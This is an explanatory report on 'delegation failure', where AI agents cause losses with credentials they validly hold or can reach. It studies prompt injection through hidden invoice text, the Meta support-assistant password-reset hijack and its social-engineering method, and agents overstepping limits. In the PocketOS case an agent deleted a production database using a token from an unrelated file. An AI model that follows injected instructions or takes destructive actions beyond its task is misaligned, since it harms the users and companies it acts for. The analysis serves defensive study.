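# Delegation failure: when an AI agent misuses permissions it was validly given

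## AI agents that act with their users' credentials

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as sending an email, changing a booking or paying a bill. It needs access to the user's accounts to do this, and people and companies now routinely grant it. Thieves sometimes steal that access, but money can also be lost without such a theft, because someone tricks the agent, or because the agent misreads its task or uses a part of the account that nobody meant it to use. "Delegation failure" is a working name for this second kind of loss and has no settled meaning in law or computer security.

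Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent can carry out the last step of a task itself. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares two requests. If a user asks for help with an email, a chatbot writes a draft and the user decides whether to send it. If a user tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to next week's conference, the agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking without further input from the user.

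Definitions of "agent" vary from field to field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) required four properties of the 30 products it catalogued instead of adopting an existing definition. Each product had to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, handle vague instructions, and change things in the world as well as converse. In practice, this meant making at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step guidance (in a tool call, the model runs another program, such as a web search or a payment form). It also meant having write access, the ability to alter data as well as read it, which means a misunderstanding can lead to a lost payment.

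### How an agent gets access

An agent working in someone's account relies on a credential, which is a password, token or key that a system accepts as proof that it should carry out a request.

The simplest way to let an agent act for a user is to give it the user's password. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains technical standards for online identity, called sharing human credentials the most pressing security threat to agent systems in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). Its members reported that private equity firms had let AI assistants log in to email and document systems as partners of the firm to examine possible acquisitions. They also reported that AI agents at insurance companies decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

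Meta's personal agent can use a stored password without seeing it, according to the company's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that OpenAI makes a similar promise for its personal agents, called Dots, when the login comes from the password manager 1Password. These measures make it harder for the password to leak, but they don't limit what the agent does after it signs in.

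An agent can access an account without a password by using a browser session that is already logged in. When a person signs in to a website, the site stores a small file, called a session cookie, in the browser, which sends it back with every later request. Whoever operates that browser is therefore signed in until the session ends. OpenAI offers a Chrome extension that lets its agent work in a session the user has already opened. A dot has its own browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. The user approves a saved login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires.

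This kind of access widened within months. In July 2026, OpenAI told users in its help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* that the remote browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments. Soon afterwards, the technology site Notebookcheck described a new form where users could enter a username, password and two-factor code for the same browser. On December 2, Dots gained the ability to use logins from password managers.

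The third route is a token, a string of characters that a service issues to a program so that the program can act on an account without knowing the password. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the user signs in to the account, reviews the permissions that the app requests, and authorises them. Most such tokens follow a standard called OAuth, which predates AI agents. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that using OAuth unchanged for agents pushes them into either replaying the user's own token or holding broad, long-lasting keys. Many tokens also work for anyone who presents them.

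### Why the receiving system usually cannot tell who is asking

*Delegation Rights* (2026) calls AI agents that act with their users' credentials "account-level proxies". They read messages, fill in forms and place orders inside the user's account, with the user's permissions. The service accepts any request that comes with a valid credential and falls within what that credential allows, without checking who or what wrote it.

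The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that when an agent logs in as a human, audit logs cannot distinguish its actions from the human's, so an investigator cannot later establish which of them was responsible. The paper calls this practice impersonation and recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that exercises it.

Websites have few easy ways to tell browsing agents from people. Many agents run on Chromium, the open-source software beneath Google Chrome, so their browser sends a generic label. *FP-Agent* (2026) concludes that neither this label nor the network address distinguishes them from people. Some AI bots identify themselves, and a new method lets them sign their requests cryptographically, but it is voluntary and not all browsing agents use it. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their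 index do not disclose by default that they are AI.

A website can tell agents from human users more reliably if it records more than ordinary logs do. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a classifier built to tell agents, humans and conventional web crawlers apart, using technical and behavioural traces recorded as AI agents and 30 human volunteers went through the same set of web pages. The paper reports that the combined traces distinguish different agents, so agents may become harder to mistake for users as detection spreads. A bank that detects an agent still has a harder problem, because the customer may well have wanted the agent there, and mouse movements and network settings don't show whether the customer wanted a particular payment.

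### Prompt injection

An AI model receives the provider's rules, the user's request, and the contents of any web page or email the agent has opened, all as text. It cannot reliably distinguish instructions from text it is only meant to read. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the model will read it and wording it so that the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker may hide the text from people by making it white on a white background or very small.

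An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without access to the agent or the user's account. If the agent reads the user's inbox, the attacker needs only the email address. In its developer documentation, Meta distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means giving a model instructions designed to override its safety features. The person who jailbreaks a chatbot is often its user, whereas the user is normally the victim of a prompt injection against a personal agent.

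Nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection. In October 2025 OpenAI's head of information security called it a "frontier, unsolved security problem", as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. More than a year later OpenAI still tells users of Dots that its protections reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it", according to Xcelcor. Meta acknowledged in a safety report that Muse Spark, the model family behind its Muse agent, was susceptible to such attacks when acting as an agent. Muse has a second agent, Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. This design is sensible, but Sentinel too can only judge whether an action looks like something the user would want.

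### How many people use such agents

Meta released Muse on September 8, 2026. Six weeks later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that a quarter of them use it daily, shopping is the most common use, and the average purchase exceeds $200. Demand was so high in the first week that Meta had to ask its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits.

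The number of people who use an agent can be lower than the number who set it up. According to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, published a few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week. A quarter of 10 million would be about 2.5 million people a day later in October, which is compatible with the weekly figure.

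OpenAI launched its Dots AI agents in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it opened them to subscribers on the $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, the agents can browse, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists everyday uses such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and starting a refund request once the user approves.

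Other people run agents themselves. OpenClaw, a free program that works on the user's own computer, can read email, manage calendars and execute commands. According to Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, it had more than 260,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026. Stars are closer to bookmarks than to installations, but they show how quickly interest grew.

### One bill-paying agent, four losses

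Suppose a user lets an agent pay the household bills. The user signs in to the bank and approves the connection, and the bank issues a token to the company that provides the agent. The user intends the agent to pay from the checking account, up to $2,000 a payment, and the bank refuses any larger payment made with the token. The agent reads incoming bills in the user's email and pays them without asking each time.

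The arrangement is hypothetical, and it goes a step further than the best-known products by replacing the last confirmation with a standing permission. OpenAI requires the user to take over from a dot to transfer money, and says that dots are designed to ask before a payment. Muse asks before a purchase and can pay with a card number that works only once. The step is small, though. According to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, Muse already makes purchases through a connector from Plaid, a company that links payment apps to bank accounts.

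Four things then go wrong, on four separate occasions.

- Case A (breach): an intruder steals the token from the agent's provider and uses it to send out $1,800. The agent plays no part.
- Case B (hijack): a fraudster emails an invoice that contains hidden text. The agent follows the text as an instruction and sends $1,800 to the fraudster.
- Case C (misdirection): the agent reads a $180 water bill as $1,800 and pays that sum to the real utility. Nobody has attacked anything.
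- Case D (overreach): the agent pays a genuine bill, in the right amount and under the limit, from a savings account. The user never meant the agent to use that account, but the login happened to reach it.

Reported incidents outside banking come close to some of these cases. In early 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, had left a database key in the code of its web page. The key exposed 1.5 million tokens, which an attacker could have used for case A. It also allowed anyone to rewrite posts that agents were reading and acting on, which would have made case B possible. Li reports the exposure but does not mention any theft.

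The Davos incident that Yao takes from the *New York Times* is harder to classify because the agent both misjudged its task, as in case C, and went beyond what its user had authorised, as in case D. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

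In the bank's files the four payments might look like this:

| Case | Credential | Account debited | Payee | Amount | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid token | Checking | New payee | $1,800 | Yes |
| B | Valid token | Checking | New payee | $1,800 | Yes |
| C | Valid token | Checking | Water utility | $1,800 | Yes |
| D | Valid token | Savings | Usual biller | As billed | Yes |

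Cases A and B produce the same entry. Case C stands out only if the bank compares the amount with earlier water bills, and a burst pipe could explain the difference. In case D, the customer was always free to pay from the savings account. The bank might notice in case A that the request came from an unfamiliar network address. This is weaker evidence than it would be for a human customer, because an agent in the cloud does not connect from the customer's home either, and an intruder inside the provider's systems could send the request from the provider's own machines. If the token named the agent as well as the user, the bank would know that the user had not typed the payment in person, but it still could not distinguish case A from the other three, because the thief would present the same token.

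Evidence from outside the bank does distinguish the cases: the provider's access logs for case A, the text of the invoice for case B, and the water bill for case C. Meta and OpenAI let users review what their agents have done, which helps, but Li, an actuary, calls the audit trail of today's agents thin. After an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, reconstructing what the agent had done and why was not straightforward. Case D may be the hardest to prove even with a perfect log, because the user may never have told anyone that the savings account was off limits.

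## What counts as a delegation failure

The bank in the bill-paying example sees almost the same record after a theft as after an agent's mistake, so a definition has to rest on facts that the bank does not hold. A delegation failure, in the working sense, is a harmful act by an agent that meets four conditions:

1. The credential is genuine. The bank or website issued it, and it still works.
2. The agent itself uses the credential.
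3. The system permits the act, because no access control stops it.
4. The principal, meaning the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, did not want the act.

The stolen token (Case A) is not a delegation failure under the test, because the intruder used the token and the agent did nothing. The fraudulent invoice, the misread water bill and the payment from savings all count as delegation failures.

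*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of AI agents that share a platform, formalises the gap between what a system permits and what a principal wants. An agent has technical permission for an action if the platform will not stop the action, and organisational delegation if someone assigned the agent the work. Access controls enforce technical permission, while delegation depends on process, review and convention. Let P be the set of actions that the platform permits, and D the set that someone assigned to the agent. A "delegated-scope violation" is an action in P but not in D that changes something in the system. For the bill-paying agent, P contains every payment of up to $2,000 from either account, and D contains only correct payments of real bills from the checking account.

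The paper excludes prompt injection and stolen credentials, so its term covers case D but not case B. In its experiments, each agent receives a written record of the resources assigned to it. An ordinary user who connects a bank account writes no such record, which makes misuse harder to identify. A fair test is how a sensible person in the agent's place would have understood what the user had told it by the time it acted. Later regret does not count, so an agent that buys the cheapest non-refundable ticket at the user's request has still done what the user wanted, even if the user then falls ill.

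The working definition covers losses of money, data or control over an account, and this requirement of harm keeps the class narrow. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) uses "delegation failures" more broadly, for mismatches between an agent's behaviour and its user's expectations, and sorts them in a taxonomy called MANDATE. The paper builds on earlier research into "delegation regret", which found that users often regret that an agent overstepped even when they rate the finished task a success. This finding is a good reason to judge the act as well as the result, but the broader usage would put a clumsily worded email in the same class as an emptied account. Case D qualifies if the payment cost the user something, such as interest or money set aside for a tax bill.

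### Hijack, misdirection and overreach

In a hijack, the agent follows an instruction from a third party, such as the fraudster's hidden text in the invoice. In a misdirection, the agent misreads the task or the facts, with no attacker involved. In an overreach, the agent uses access that the principal never meant it to use.

The misread water bill is a misdirection about facts. A complaint on the forum of Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, may be an example of a misdirection about the task. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer posting as johanstivenrengifo describes asking an agent to analyse a connection error. According to the post, the agent deleted the database and the disk that held its data, then set up an empty database. Nobody has confirmed the post. If it is accurate, the agent treated a request for a diagnosis as a request for a repair.

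The kinds of delegation failure can overlap. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of how agents pass authority to one another, lists a threat in which injected text causes an agent to use permissions beyond those its task requires. That is both a hijack and an overreach. Checking for each kind in a fixed order avoids counting the event twice. If a third party supplied the instruction, the event is a hijack, whatever access the agent used. If no third party did, and the agent used access that the principal never meant it to use, it is an overreach. Any other delegation failure is misdirection.

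These labels do not settle who is to blame. *Permitted but Unauthorized* considers a dishonest insider who controls the menu of tools and resources that an agent sees. The insider adds items that belong to someone else's work, without changing the agent's task or permissions. The insider can easily defend the longer menu as a performance improvement, no permission system records a refusal, and whatever follows appears in the log as the agent's action. Although the insider arranged the outcome, it is an overreach because the insider never gave the agent an instruction.

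### Breaches, dishonest employees, malfunctions and scams

Several familiar kinds of loss meet some of the four conditions. They differ from a delegation failure mainly in who performs the act.

| Kind of loss | Genuine credential | Who acts | System permits the act | Principal did not want it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation failure | Yes | AI agent | Yes | Yes |
| Breach | Sometimes | Outsider | Sometimes | Yes |
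| Employee dishonesty | Yes | Employee | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary software malfunction | Usually | Conventional program | Usually | Yes |
| Scam that the user approves | Yes | User | Yes | Not at the time |

A single attack can involve both a hijack and a breach. *Delegation Without Trust* separates an agent that an attacker manipulates (a hijack), where "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended", from a token that an attacker copies and replays from somewhere else (a breach). *Silent Egress* (2026) studies web pages whose text induces an agent to send data to an attacker. If the data include a token, and the attacker then logs in with it, the hijack has led to a breach. Sending the token and logging in with it need separate labels, because the agent did only the first.

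An accounts clerk who pays a fake supplier also uses a valid login to do something the system permits but the employer does not want. But the clerk intends to steal and usually keeps the money. The bill-paying agent gains nothing from paying a fraudster, so an investigator will find a motive only for the fraudster.

Malfunctions are harder to distinguish from delegation failures because an AI agent is itself software. When a conventional payment program puts a decimal point in the wrong place, an engineer can usually find the faulty line of code, and the program will repeat the error on the next identical bill. A language model that reads $180 as $1,800 may have no such line, and may read the same bill correctly on the next attempt. One practical test is to imagine a fixed web form in place of the model. If the same input would have caused the same loss, the model's interpretation did not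 contribute to it, and the event was an ordinary malfunction.

In a typical scam, a fraudster deceives a person into approving a payment. Agents complicate this because many ask for confirmation before they pay. Suppose hidden text in an invoice leads an agent to propose a payment to a fraudster, and the user taps "approve". If the screen showed the true payee and amount, the user made the decision and the loss counts as a scam. If the agent's summary described the payment as the water bill, the user never approved the actual payment, so the case is still a hijack.

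### Hardy's confused deputy

Long before AI agents existed, computer scientists knew that programs could misuse valid permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time to many customers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

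The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse every file in SYSX either, since someone with proper access might want to write there. A special rule for BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed and would need updating whenever Tymshare added another. The code had been correct until Tymshare granted the licence.

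Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. Tymshare had given it the licence for writing statistics, and the customer had given it the authority to write debugging output. The compiler could not indicate to the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command that let a program switch between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources.

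Hardy preferred a design built on capabilities, each of which identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the customer gives the compiler another for the debugging output. A customer who isn't allowed to write to BILL has no BILL capability to give the compiler, so the trick fails even though the compiler doesn't check file names.

### What an AI deputy adds

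*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three differences between AI agents and Hardy's case. Tymshare's customer had to know a file name and put it in the right place in a command, whereas an AI agent accepts instructions in ordinary language, and these can reach it through anything it reads. A model's decisions also depend on the wording of its input and vary from run to run. Finally, authority now passes along a chain of people, companies, agents and services.

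It gives an example close to case B. A user authorises one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The agent opens a message containing an attacker's request for a payment. It passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was only to read. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays. The service can check who called it, but it cannot find out that a line in an email started the sequence.

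*Silent Egress* identifies a further change from older confused-deputy attacks, in which it was unclear which principal the program was serving. Attacks on AI agents make it unclear what the principal meant, since injected text can pass for part of the request.

This difference limits how much Hardy's remedy can help. In case D, a capability for the checking account alone would have kept the agent out of savings. In case B, separating the agent's authorities would not help, because the agent uses the user's permission to pay bills from checking whether the invoice is honest or fraudulent. Restricting that permission to a list of known billers would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the agent from paying a new plumber.

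Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that prompt injection be treated as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The news site The Record reports that, in the agency's view, the traditional fixes for a confused deputy do not apply to language models. Training may add to the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that the confused-deputy pattern can get round many processes that involve no AI, but that developers do not generally train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

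"Confused deputy" does not mean the same as "hijack", however, because writers define it differently. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term for cases in which the agent has a permission that the logged-in user lacks. In its example, an employee who cannot open the personnel database asks a company's agent to show everyone's salaries, and the agent uses its own access to answer. Case B does not meet this definition, because the user who set the task was entitled to pay from the account, but it is a standard confused deputy under the looser usage of *Silent Egress*.

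### Meta's support assistant and the Instagram accounts

In March 2026, Meta began offering an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that Meta had announced the assistant would be able to reset passwords. Within weeks, attackers were using it to take over other people's Instagram accounts.

Videos that circulated among hackers at the end of May showed the method. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises a computer's location, to appear near the account owner's home, then requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. One message that 404 Media quoted began "Just link my new email address" and included the target's username and a promise to send back the code. The assistant sent a code to the new address, so the attacker didn't need access to the owner's email account. After the attacker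 typed the code into the chat, the assistant displayed a button for resetting the password. According to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot*, the news site TechCrunch verified that the mailbox shown in the video had received the code.

The accounts reportedly affected included those of the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, as well as the dormant Obama White House account. Meta disputed the White House case, according to a timeline by NHIMG, a group that advises companies on machine identities. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers had posted pro-Iranian images on some accounts and claimed to have taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

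Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The notices date the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May. Most of the known activity therefore came before June, although NHIMG's timeline includes reports of further takeovers on 2 June.

According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, the company counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), and whose account an unauthorised party had probably entered. Meta called its count of 37 people in Nebraska an upper bound, since some of the account owners may have reset their own passwords. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* applies the same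 caution to the national total. The newsletter this week in security, in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrote "at least 20,225", which treats an upper bound as a minimum. The figure does, however, exclude accounts with two-factor authentication. Attackers could request resets for these accounts, as Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) notes, but could not then enter them.

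Some reports added that Meta had denied any breach of its systems, but that denial probably belongs to a different incident. The CyberSec Guru's blog post *The Meta AI exploit* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that an outside party had been able to request password reset emails and that "there was no breach of our systems". SiliconANGLE's *Instagram denies data breach after password reset emails spark leak claims* (2026) shows that Meta had issued a statement in almost the same words in January, after a wave of unwanted reset emails. Krebs on Security cited the blog for a similar claim, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* also repeated the denial. The blog is unreliable on other points too. It dates Meta's fix to a Friday, two days before the discovery date in Meta's filing, and claims that the attack defeated two-factor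 authentication. Meta did tell the press on June 1 that it had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts.

Meta was the principal, because it held the power to change how someone recovers an Instagram account and had connected its assistant to that power. It did not want strangers to receive reset links. The harm fell on the account owners, who had delegated nothing, and some of whom may never have used the assistant. The definition can cover this case without changes, since it does not require the principal and the victim to be the same.

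A third party supplied the instruction, which points to a hijack. The Decoder considers the attack a prompt injection at its core, whereas Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thinks it hardly qualifies as one. Willison has the better case. The assistant was there to take requests from people who could not log in, and the attackers made such a request and lied about who they were. They did not hide any text or override any rule, but the attack could still be a hijack because a hijack requires neither.

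This incident may not meet the condition that the agent itself must use the credential. Meta told Nebraska that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in "a separate code path" had skipped a check. That check should have refused the request if the address the requester gave differed from the one on the account. By Meta's account, a plain web form missing the same check would have sent the same link, so the incident was an ordinary software malfunction. Meta's planned repair fits this account, because it fixes the check without changing the model.

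The videos suggest that the assistant played a larger part, since it took a request to link an address, sent the code, accepted it back and offered the reset. Only Meta's internal logs could show whether the model chose these steps or merely passed the address to a fixed procedure. NHIMG recalls that attackers had earlier talked support staff into resetting access at MGM Resorts, so The Next Web is too generous to human agents when it argues that one would have verified the caller's identity.

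The incident is best treated as a probable hijack, with a software fault as a joint cause. That label covers the assistant's part, up to the delivery of the code or link. When the attackers set new passwords and logged in, they were acting directly with their own working credentials, which is a breach. Loosening the definition to make this case fit easily would be a mistake. If every harmful act that passes through an AI agent counted, any faulty web form would become a delegation failure once a company put a chatbot in front of it.

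### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers depended on. The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted the next day.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. According to Crane, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for the token it needed to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove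 web domains. The agent used it to send one command, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the live data, without asking for confirmation. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's backups of the volume seemed to have gone too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything more.

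Railway recovered the data a few days later. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab said the customer was running again "with all their data". Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable in its dashboard. Railway has since given deletions made through its API the same 48-hour delay that dashboard deletions already had. The recovery depended on how the agent had destroyed the data. When another customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a reply on Railway's forum explained that the company had restored PocketOS from a snapshot kept for deleted volumes. That safeguard did not apply to docrocket-mad, whose volume was intact but whose data had been wiped by a command inside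 the database.

Crane and Railway agree on much of what happened. Abdelwahab confirms that a valid token authorised the deletion of a live volume, that the agent found the token on the user's machine, and that the token gave access to everything in the account. The two sides disagree on whether PocketOS could have avoided this. Crane claimed that every Railway token had unlimited permissions, while Abdelwahab lists existing tokens with narrower permissions and concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

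The rest of the account depends largely on Crane. Railway's records can show which token was used and what was done with it, but not what PocketOS had asked the agent to do, how the agent found the file, or what the company intended the token for. Crane had reasons to stress his suppliers' failings, and he wrote while his customers were still without their data. He later accepted some responsibility. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes him as saying "our mistake was having a production key on our computer".

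Crane's most quoted evidence is the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and that it had broken its own rules. The confession is useful because it repeats a rule against destructive commands the user has not requested, which Crane says matches his project's settings. But it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to an angry question, and it may be only a plausible story about a known outcome. The commands the agent ran and the files it opened would be better evidence.

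If Crane's account is right, the case easily meets three of the conditions, because the agent itself sent the command, Railway's system permitted it, and PocketOS did not want it. The agent may also have mistaken live data for test data, which by itself would be a misdirection. But even if the data had been test data, the agent would still have deleted a volume with a token that PocketOS kept for managing domains, which makes the event an overreach.

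The credential makes PocketOS a doubtful case, because the token was genuine but nobody had given it to the agent. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) quotes a security executive who asks why anyone gave an AI agent production credentials. By Crane's account, nobody knowingly did. PocketOS gave the agent access to a computer, and the token was on it. A human contractor who found the key to a safe in a desk drawer could hardly claim that the employer had handed it over. PocketOS would not count under a strict definition, limited to permissions that the principal validly granted to the agent.

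The definition should cover credentials that an agent can reach as well as those it holds. Users rarely approve credentials one at a time. They give the agent access to a folder, a browser or an inbox, which also gives it access to any credentials inside. A strict definition would exclude losses from the misuse of these credentials, even though no outsider was involved and the principal's own grant of access made the losses possible.

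The extension should cover only credentials that belong to the principal and that the agent reaches through access the principal gave. An agent that broke into a system where its principal had no account would fall outside the definition, because the principal had no such access to delegate.

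## OAuth permissions that reach further than their purpose

How much of its principal's accounts an AI agent can access often depends on OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in a user's account on another without the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with the older practice of sharing passwords. A company that wanted a user's data had to store the password, typically in plain text, and could then use the whole account for as long as the password worked. The user could revoke that company's access only by changing the password, which cut off every other company too. A break-in at any of these companies exposed the password and all the data it protected.

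In Hardt's example of the alternative, a printing service needs photos that a user keeps on another website. The user signs in to a server that the photo site trusts, and the server issues the printing service a token for the photos.

### From consent to revocation

In the bill-paying example, the connection works as follows:

1. The agent's provider sends the user to the bank's website with a request for certain scopes. In an OAuth request, a scope is a label that the bank has defined for a type of access, such as reading balances or making payments.
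2. The user signs in to the bank, which displays a consent screen with the provider's name and the access it wants. If the user agrees, the bank sends the provider a code.
3. The provider trades the code for an access token, and the agent presents this token with each payment. The bank checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request.
4. The access token expires. The bank may also have issued a refresh token, which the provider can trade for a new access token without involving the user.
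5. The user or the bank can revoke the provider's access without disturbing any other service that connects to the account.

Refresh tokens let an agent pay a bill while the user is asleep, but they also let it keep its access after the user has forgotten granting it. It can be hard to see how much access a refresh token allows. Parecki (2026), in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, describes services that receive a narrow access token with a refresh token that can fetch broader ones. Parecki wants the server to state the refresh token's full scope when it issues the token.

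Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software. MCP requires OAuth 2.1, a newer version of OAuth that better protects the exchange of tokens. But *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that OAuth 2.1 handles delegation and scopes exactly as the previous version did.

### How permissions outgrow the task

Scope creep is the growth of permissions beyond what the work requires. It often begins with coarse scopes, because an app can request only the scopes a service offers. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of an email summariser that can also send and delete messages. Another tool needs only a single project folder but can change anything in the user's home directory. PocketOS's account-wide token for managing web domains was an extreme case.

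Developers also have reasons to request every permission at the start. A second consent screen interrupts the user, and the developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know what the user will ask it to do. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) finds that MCP applications often run with excessive privileges, and gives a similar reason. A phone app has a defined use, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, whereas an MCP application may have to serve almost any request.

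Permissions seldom shrink once granted. According to *MCP-38*, developers request more scopes when they add a feature to a tool, but never give any up when they remove a feature. Old consent can also cover new features. Suppose users let an app read and send email so that it could schedule their messages. If the developer later adds an AI agent that answers messages by itself, the existing token allows this, and no new consent screen appears.

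It is uncertain how common excessive permissions are. In *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, Kolhe (2026) writes that 97% of "non-human identities", the accounts and credentials that programs use, have them. But Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for managing such identities.

Better-designed scopes would remove some of this excess, but they cannot express a purpose. An email service can offer a scope for sending email, but not one for sending only the emails that arrange next week's meeting, because its server cannot check what a message is for. Similarly, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that a scope is enough for a request to read someone's profile but cannot limit a transfer to 45 euros for a particular merchant.

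*Permitted but Unauthorized* calls the set of permitted actions P and the set of actions the user assigned to the agent D. OAuth lets the bank enforce P but gives it no record of D. A power of attorney can state its purpose in words for a person to interpret, but a server can only check a request against a scope.

### The Google Docs worm, Salesloft Drift and Vercel

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving what looked like an invitation from a contact to open a Google Doc. The link led to a genuine Google sign-in page and then to a request for access from an app called "Google Docs". Gizmodo reported that an attacker had registered the app with Google under that name. According to Tom's Hardware, the app requested permission to read, send, delete and manage email. It sent further invitations to the contacts of everyone who agreed.

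Google (2017) reported that it had stopped the campaign within an hour and revoked all the access the attacker had gained. It said the campaign affected fewer than 0.1% of its users. News reports estimated a million people by taking 0.1% of Gmail's billion or more users, but Google had given 0.1% as an upper limit. In a statement that Fordham University (2017) reproduced, Google said the campaign had used contact information and exposed no other data, so the attacker seems to have used only a small part of the access that users had granted.

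In this incident, an attacker used an app with a false name to trick users into granting it permissions. The consent screen worked normally, and nobody stole a token. The app had belonged to the attacker from the start, so no agent of the users misused anything.

The Salesloft thefts of 2025 began with access that customers had legitimately granted to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent. Companies put Drift on their websites and connect it to their customer records at Salesforce. Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the investigation that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, finished on 30 September. Mandiant found that an intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.

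Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from Salesforce to at least 8–18 August. The intruder exported large volumes of data and searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and used them to read email in a very small number of accounts. OAuth did limit the damage in the email thefts, because those tokens opened only the accounts connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

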